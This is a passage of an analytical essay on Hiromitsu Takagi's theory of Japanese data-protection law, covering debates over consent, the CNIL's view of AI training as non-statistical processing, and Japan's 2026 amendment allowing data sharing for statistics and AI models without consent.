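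Takagi replied that Mori had confused consent with rights. He would keep the rights to access, correct and stop the use of data, but he does not consider consent a right. Because people cannot supervise companies effectively, he wants the regulator to do it alongside them. Mori had also argued that, "needless to say", the person must be involved in each step when a company collects, profiles or shares data before turning it into statistics. Takagi objected that "needless to say" was not a reason. He said profiles that end up only in statistics harm nobody, because the harm comes from decisions. He partly conceded the point about sharing, agreeing that the law must bind the recipient to the statistical purpose and prevent it from passing the data on.

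This answers the argument about risk but not the one about respect. If people are entitled to a say in what happens to their information, denying them that say can be wrong even when no harm results. Takagi denies that they have this entitlement, but his history of the statute cannot prove him right, because it covers only what the drafters intended.

MyDataJapan, an organisation of mainly IT specialists, defended people's control over their data on practical grounds. It wants people to understand the risks beforehand and manage their data as they choose, with software built for the purpose. It complained that companies reveal too little about the data they hold for anyone to judge the risk. Takagi called this the logic of the strong, because it requires people to understand data and have time to manage it. He argued that only experts can assess the risks, however much a company discloses.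 He agreed that companies should disclose more, so that consumers can find improper processing and object to it. But this means his own scheme also relies to some extent on alert consumers. A borrower is unlikely to guess that her credit limit depends on her playlists, and if she doesn't, the regulator has to find out by itself.

Consumer groups said that the existing system of consent was itself harmful. When the PPC's staff asked サステナビリティ消費者会議, a consumer organisation, what damage it had in mind, it said that people have no real choice when they have to use a service and cannot do so without agreeing to its terms. Takagi replied that, apart from leaks, the groups did not know what they were complaining about, and that they ought to demand an end to decisions based on irrelevant data. In his account, Japan made consent the rule for sharing data because nobody could say what improper processing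 was, and so left consumers to work it out. Requests for consent then make consumers anxious, because they suspect a trap or fear that whatever follows will be their own fault.

Both sides therefore dislike forced consent, but the consumer groups want people to have a real choice, while Takagi wants consent to be needed less often. His description of the groups is also unfair to some of them. Shufuren (主婦連合会), the federation of housewives' associations, told the PPC that the law should depend less on self-governance, say more clearly which uses are allowed, and rule out some risks altogether. That part of its submission is consistent with Takagi's views, but Shufuren went further than he does by also asking for a right to move one's data from one service to another.

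Among scholars, Shishido doubted that there was much of the control theory to abandon. He told the panel that constitutional scholars had never seen the APPI as putting the theory into effect, and that the act would be a piece of junk by the theory's standards. He said the theory belonged to the relationship between citizens and the state, for example to the question of whether a government may collect information at all, and he advised against officially rejecting it. Takagi himself notes that the government has declined to adopt the theory since the 1988 act. He only suspects that it influenced the consent rule, and the history he presented to the panel does not prove that it did. The theory still has supporters in the current debate. A digest of opinions that the PPC compiled in April 2025 includes a demand that the law recognise control as the central interest it protects.

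Takanori Ida, an economist at Kyoto University, sided with Takagi, arguing that people have limited attention and cannot manage their information rationally. Kaori Ishii, a law professor at Chuo University, had told the PPC much the same about self-governance and the person's involvement. She concluded that companies should protect people by default, without requiring any effort from them. It is therefore possible to share Takagi's doubts about consent without agreeing that only decisions matter.

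Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a law professor at Keio University, may make the best modern case for control. In a 2025 talk he described someone watching a video alone at home. The streaming company necessarily knows what the viewer is watching, so closing the door no longer gives him privacy. But he can still choose whether the information goes further, such as to an advertising company. Yamamoto defines privacy as this choice of whom to share with, together with safeguards that ensure the choice is respected. The viewer may care about it a lot even if no one ever makes a decision about him.

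European law partly supports Takagi. In *個人情報保護の私法的基礎に関する序論的考察（3）*, Nozomi Yamada (山田, 2026) traces the GDPR to Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which grants everyone a right to the protection of their personal data, separate from the right to private life. Article 8 also requires organisations to process data for specified purposes, which makes it difficult to call the limit on purpose a mere means in Europe today. But it allows processing on a legitimate basis other than consent, as Takagi says. Yamada also concludes in the last part of the study, *個人情報保護の私法的基礎に関する序論的考察（4・完）* (山田, 2026), that exclusive control is the wrong legal model for personal data.

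Takagi told the panel that Japan could not move forward until it had chosen between the two theories. His own comparison with South Korea suggests otherwise. The Korean Constitutional Court recognised a right to determine the use of one's information in 2005. In 2020 the legislature allowed companies to use pseudonymised data for statistics and research without consent, and civic groups complained that this violated the right. The court rejected their complaint in 2023, so Korea kept the right while allowing these uses. The PPC did not choose between the theories either. In December 2024 it left the four risks unranked, but acknowledged that people may not need to be involved where the use of their data has no direct effect on them.

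## AI training, Japan's 2026 amendment and the charge that he changed sides

Takagi thinks training an AI model does not directly affect the people whose data is used. If people need no say in such uses, they need no say in training. He separates creating a model, when a developer trains it on many people's data, from applying it, when someone uses it to judge a particular person. In his view, creating a model is statistical processing and harms nobody, so the law should regulate how the model is applied.

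### Training as statistics

A simple invented example shows what he means. A lender has the records of 10,000 past borrowers. Of the 1,000 who had missed a payment the year before, 200 failed to repay, as did 270 of the other 9,000. The lender's program calculates the two default rates, 20 percent and 3 percent, and these rates are the model. When a new customer applies, the lender can't learn anything about her from the rates alone, so it has to look up whether she has missed a payment. It treats her differently from other people only after that step, so this is where Takagi would apply the relevance principle.

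A neural network may have billions of numbers in place of these two. Takagi considers this a difference in complexity, not in kind, since both programs extract general patterns from individual records. He sees no principled reason for the law to treat the small model as statistics but not the large one.

In his slides for the January 2025 panel, Takagi argues separately that text and pictures developers collect from the web are outside the law because nobody has organised them by person. Ichiro Sato, a professor at NII, had told the PPC a month earlier that the structure of data was no longer a good test. According to the minutes, he said that people can now search for almost any name in a text or face in a picture, and that the definition should depend on whether such a search is possible. By that standard, a large collection of web pages could well fall under the law, and the developer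 would have to rely on the argument about statistics.

### The dispute with the CNIL

The French regulator, the CNIL, rejected that argument in its AI guidance of April 2024. The GDPR presumes that statistical reuse of data is compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected it, but the CNIL did not extend this presumption to machine learning. In its view, statistical processing must aim only at producing aggregated data "for themselves", not at "taking subsequent decisions, individual or collective". Training fails this test because a developer trains a model in order to use it.

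In his diary entry of 11 February 2026, Takagi objects that most ordinary statistics would fail it too. Governments conduct a census to plan infrastructure, and insurers analyse claims to set their rates. He traces the CNIL's mistake to a change in wording:

| Text | What organisations must keep out of decisions about a particular person |
|---|---|
| 1995 directive, recital 29 | "the data" |
| 1997 Council of Europe recommendation, explanatory memorandum | Personal data collected and processed for statistics |
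| GDPR, recital 162 | "this result or the personal data" |

The 1997 memorandum distinguishes general decisions, such as laws and vaccination campaigns, from individual ones, such as admission, taxation or benefits. Organisations may use personal data collected for statistics to make general decisions, but not individual ones. A tax office, for example, may not use someone's census form to assess her tax. Takagi concludes that the rule restricts the use of the data that go into the statistics, but leaves people free to use the results.

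The GDPR's recital, however, also mentions the result. Takagi admits that its wording most naturally extends the ban to the statistics themselves, but he thinks the history supports a different reading. The directive had to tell member states which safeguards to put into their own laws. The GDPR applies directly, so he reads its recital as explaining why statistics get favourable treatment, not as defining them. He found no sign in the drafting papers that anyone intended a change. His explanation is plausible, but he found no paper that confirms it either, and the literal text supports the CNIL's reading.

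The 1997 memorandum also supports his case less well than he suggests. He describes a bank that compares an applicant's income with a published average, and counts this among the "general decisions" that the memorandum allows. But whether to lend to one applicant is plainly an individual decision. Another sentence in the memorandum would support him better. It forbids any connection between supplying data for statistics and being the subject of an individual decision. The bank makes no such connection, because it uses the applicant's own income whether or not she took part in the survey behind the average. The same reasoning would cover a trained model. However, the memorandum also assumes that statistical information can never have "direct or individualised consequences", and a credit-scoring model is designed to have them.

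His practical argument is better. The CNIL lets developers do the same training on another legal ground, such as legitimate interest, so its reading does not stop them from building a harmful model. Takagi says only the paperwork changes. This goes a little too far, because a company relying on legitimate interest has to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. Still, a lawfully trained model can be used unfairly, and the CNIL's test does not address that.

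### Drafting with ChatGPT and Claude

Takagi drafted the entry with two AI systems and published many of his prompts below it. He used ChatGPT to find sources and test points, and Claude to write the text in English, French and Japanese. The prompts show that the main argument was his. He gave both systems one of his earlier diary entries, corrected ChatGPT's claim that the Council of Europe had taken the same position as recital 162, and decided the order of the argument. When ChatGPT proposed changes to make the text harder to attack, he answered that weakening the language was a bad move because he had to refute the CNIL.

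Takagi also had a motive that appears in the prompts but not in the article. Japan was about to permit what the CNIL had excluded, and he feared this could affect the EU's recognition of Japanese law as equivalent to its own. He told Claude to avoid the subject of Japan and argue from the EU's point of view.

The CNIL had given three examples of processing that is not statistical: an alert when a crowd becomes too dense, an advertisement shown as someone walks past, and a barrier that closes when a place is full. Takagi told Claude that he doubted the first and third because they do not treat anyone differently on the basis of personal data, but the published article calls all three "well-chosen".

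The French version, which Takagi wanted the CNIL to read, has a more serious error. It opens the memorandum's paragraph on the two types of decision by stating that organisations may use statistical results for both. That statement is not in the English version, and would settle much of the dispute in Takagi's favour. He had noticed a wrong opening in the English draft and asked Claude to correct it, but the error remains in the French text, which the article labels as its own translation.

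### Sogabe's objection

Masahiro Sogabe, a law professor at Kyoto University, had raised a related doubt in November 2023, when he commented on an article in the legal journal NBL that likened training to producing statistics. Sogabe found the comparison persuasive but pointed to a possible difference. Companies may use trained parameters to evaluate people, though not necessarily the people in the training data, whereas statistics are not always used that way. He suggested that this indirect effect might matter if the law exists to prevent disadvantages to individuals, and gave fairness as the typical concern.

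Takagi replied that people use statistics to evaluate individuals all the time. Once someone publishes an average, others can sort people into those above and below it. He added that no one can use an average or a model to evaluate a person without some data about that person, and that the law can regulate the use of that data.

This refutes the idea that models differ from statistics because people use them for evaluation, but it does not fully address fairness. Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on the choices of managers who marked women down for career breaks. Work experience is relevant to the job, so a check on the applicant's data may find nothing wrong, but the model has learned to give a break too much weight. Takagi's theory can address this, since he also requires the logic of a decision to be sound, but someone then has to examine the model, and probably its training data.

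He keeps the two stages strictly apart. A 2022 document by the PPC's staff gives an example of improper use in which a company trains an AI system on pseudonymised data, intending to support illegal discrimination. Takagi wants the example corrected because it concerns training data, not the data of the people the system would judge. His distinction seems too rigid here. If a company's only reason for training a model is to discriminate illegally, the regulator has little reason to wait until it does so.

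### Models that repeat their training data

A language model can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training text, including facts about a named person. Statistics like those in the small lending model can also reveal facts about one person. If the lender divides its table by postcode, age and occupation, some cells will contain only one borrower, and a failure rate of 100 percent in such a cell reveals that this person did not repay.

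At a JILIS round table in February 2025, the lawyer Yuki Kuroda raised the problem of cells that contain only one person and questioned the analogy between statistics and AI. Takagi answered that statisticians have long dealt with small cells through statistical disclosure control. JR East does this when it hides passenger counts below 30.

He gave a different answer for language models in his June 2024 opinion to the PPC. His diary entry of 28 January 2026 quotes the opinion in a critique, written by Claude, of a paper by the American law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog. He argued that a language model does not record text as it stands, but breaks up its meaning and spreads it across a mathematical space with many dimensions. If the model still produces unsuitable information about people, he argued, the PPC should take issue with AI services that fail to suppress such output.

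So Takagi addresses only part of the problem. His description of how a model stores text does not explain why a passage sometimes comes out whole. An output filter also protects people only while it works, and someone with a copy of the model may be able to remove the filter. The February entry largely avoids the subject by leaving leaks and re-identification to "separate safeguards". According to its notes, Claude added the sentence about safeguards to stop opponents from shifting the argument to matters such as membership inference (working out whether someone's data was in the training set).

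His own comparison with statistics suggests a stricter answer. Statistical offices check their tables for small cells before publishing them. If a model is a kind of statistic, its developer should have a duty at the creation stage to check what it can reveal before releasing it.

### From written opinions to a change in the law

Takagi first put his case to the PPC in *個人情報保護法3年ごと見直し令和6年に対する意見* (高木 2024), an opinion dated 12 June 2024. According to his slides, the opinion criticised the APPI for overregulating the use of data and generative AI. In October the PPC published a list of basic questions. He answered them on 21 November with his theory of the law's purpose, which he repeated to the government panel on 21 January 2025. In a third opinion, in February, he pointed out that the PPC does not regard a company as sharing data with a cloud provider if the provider does not handle the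 data, and suggested that the same reasoning might apply to AI training.

Businesses had asked for something similar before his first opinion. The requests that the Digital Agency gathered in April 2024 include a proposal to let specialised firms combine pseudonymised data from several companies for statistical analysis. The PPC also received 2,448 comments on its interim report that summer. It published its plan for the rest of the review on 22 January 2025, the day after Takagi spoke to the panel, so his talk can hardly have influenced it. The PPC's staff then proposed, in a chart, to drop the consent requirement for statistics, including AI development that counts as statistics. His November opinion may have helped, but many others had also given their views.

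Parliament passed the amendment on 10 July 2026. Its statistical-processing exception allows a company to give personal data to another company without consent. It also allows a company to collect sensitive information, such as a person's beliefs, medical history or criminal record, if that information is already public. In both cases the only permitted purpose is to make statistics or AI models that no longer correspond to particular individuals. A paper by the PPC's staff of 1 October 2026 gives the main conditions:

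- The companies must publish their names and what they intend to make.
- The company that supplies the data and the one that receives it must agree in writing that the data serves only this purpose.
- The recipient may not use the data for anything else, and may not pass it on outside the exception.
- It must keep the data secure, prevent anyone from restoring the original records, and delete what it no longer needs.
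- The supplier must leave out high-risk data that the work does not require, unless removing it is technically difficult.

In October the PPC was still working out the detailed rules on which statistics and AI projects carry a low enough risk to qualify, and what companies must publish. Guidelines will explain when a company needs the data. The committee in parliament's lower house asked the government not to interpret the exception narrowly, while the upper house committee asked for a "proper" interpretation and wanted the government to consider the risk that a model might identify people or infer sensitive facts about them.

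The exception resembles Takagi's proposals in several respects, but not in all:

| Question | Takagi | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing data for statistics without consent | Yes, with a legal ban on other uses | Yes, with a legal ban on other uses |
| Security duties | Keep | Keep, and add deletion |
| Web text collected for training | Outside the law | Public sensitive information covered, but no consent needed |
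| Requests to stop using the data | Unnecessary for statistics | Still available |
| Models that reveal individuals | Act against the output | Exclude them from the exception |

Takagi also wanted the statute to include a relevance requirement to protect people when someone applies a model to them. The PPC's description of the exception does not include one. When a member of parliament asked how the bill would regulate profiling, the PPC's secretary-general referred to the existing ban on improper use. On Takagi's own theory, this leaves a gap, because training a model is now easier but the law has no clear rule about which data a company may feed into it when judging someone.

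### Supporters and critics

Katsuya Uga, a professor emeritus at the University of Tokyo, supported the exception in BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), an interview from before the bill passed. He said developers who collect web pages can hardly avoid sensitive information and cannot realistically ask everyone for consent, so the most conscientious companies hesitate. But he regretted the weak enforcement. The new financial penalties do not cover leaks caused by poor security, and business opposition had stopped a plan to let organisations sue on people's behalf. The PPC has about 240 staff and had issued only one emergency order in 20 years. Weak enforcement is a problem for Takagi too, because he wants data protection to rely more on the regulator and less on individual consent.

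Mikishi Daimon, a Communist member of the upper house, objected that the bill would let companies share medical histories under people's real names without consent. The party's newspaper reports that he cited an American lawsuit alleging that a Workday recruitment tool rejected applicants because of race, age or disability. The lawsuit is a good argument for regulating how employers use such tools, which Takagi would agree with, but a weaker one against sharing data for training. Daimon's complaint about medical histories is different, because patients may object to strangers having their records, however they are used. 湯淺 (2026) also warned that using data without consent raises the risk of privacy violations and crime (*｢個人情報保護法改正｣でAI開発は進むが･･･"本人の同意なし"でデータ利用→高まる｢プライバシー侵害｣｢犯罪｣のリスク*).

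Takagi had expected such objections. In January 2026 he wrote that he no longer heard opposition to the plan, but that the press and the bar federation would probably protest once parliament took it up. His opinion of the final law is unconfirmed.

### Did he go over to business?

On a reference slide for the January 2025 panel, which he marked to skip in the talk, Takagi asks whether he and his colleagues had defected to the business world. He answers in writing that his position has been the same from the beginning. He had always accepted the use of personal data to make statistics. He says the problem in the Suica affair was the practice of treating records as non-personal once the names were removed, which put them beyond legal control. He did not object to the statistical purpose, and thought Japan's rule on sharing data obstructed it.

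His known work from 2013 to 2015 supports the part about pseudonymised records, judging by the titles of his talk on identifiability and his paper on anonymisation. He has not abandoned that view.

There is less evidence that he accepted statistical reuse of data at the time. The titles do not mention it, and the earliest proposal on his slide is from 2016 and concerns medical data. A diary entry from April 2025 gives his position slight support. Its title describes it as the conclusion of some twelve years' work on why the law permits such reuse, so he was apparently thinking about the question around the time of the Suica dispute. However, this does not show what his answer was in 2013.

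His reasons have changed more clearly. In February 2026 he wrote that he had been arguing for four years that data protection law is about controlling decisions, so the argument dates from about 2022. It is now the basis of his case against the consent rule. He may have accepted statistical uses of data all along, but during the Suica affair he did not have this theory to justify them.

The 2026 exception also helps explain his distinction. JR East could now give Hitachi travel records for its station reports without asking passengers, but the law would require Hitachi to use them only for those reports. In 2013 the transport ministry accepted that the records were not personal information, and on that view the APPI placed no such limit on Hitachi. If Takagi's complaint was about the missing limit, he can support the exception without contradicting himself. A passenger who wanted to be asked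 would still have reason to complain.

His proposals overlap with what companies want, especially on consent. But a lender that makes money by judging customers by their taste in music would have little reason to welcome his relevance principle.
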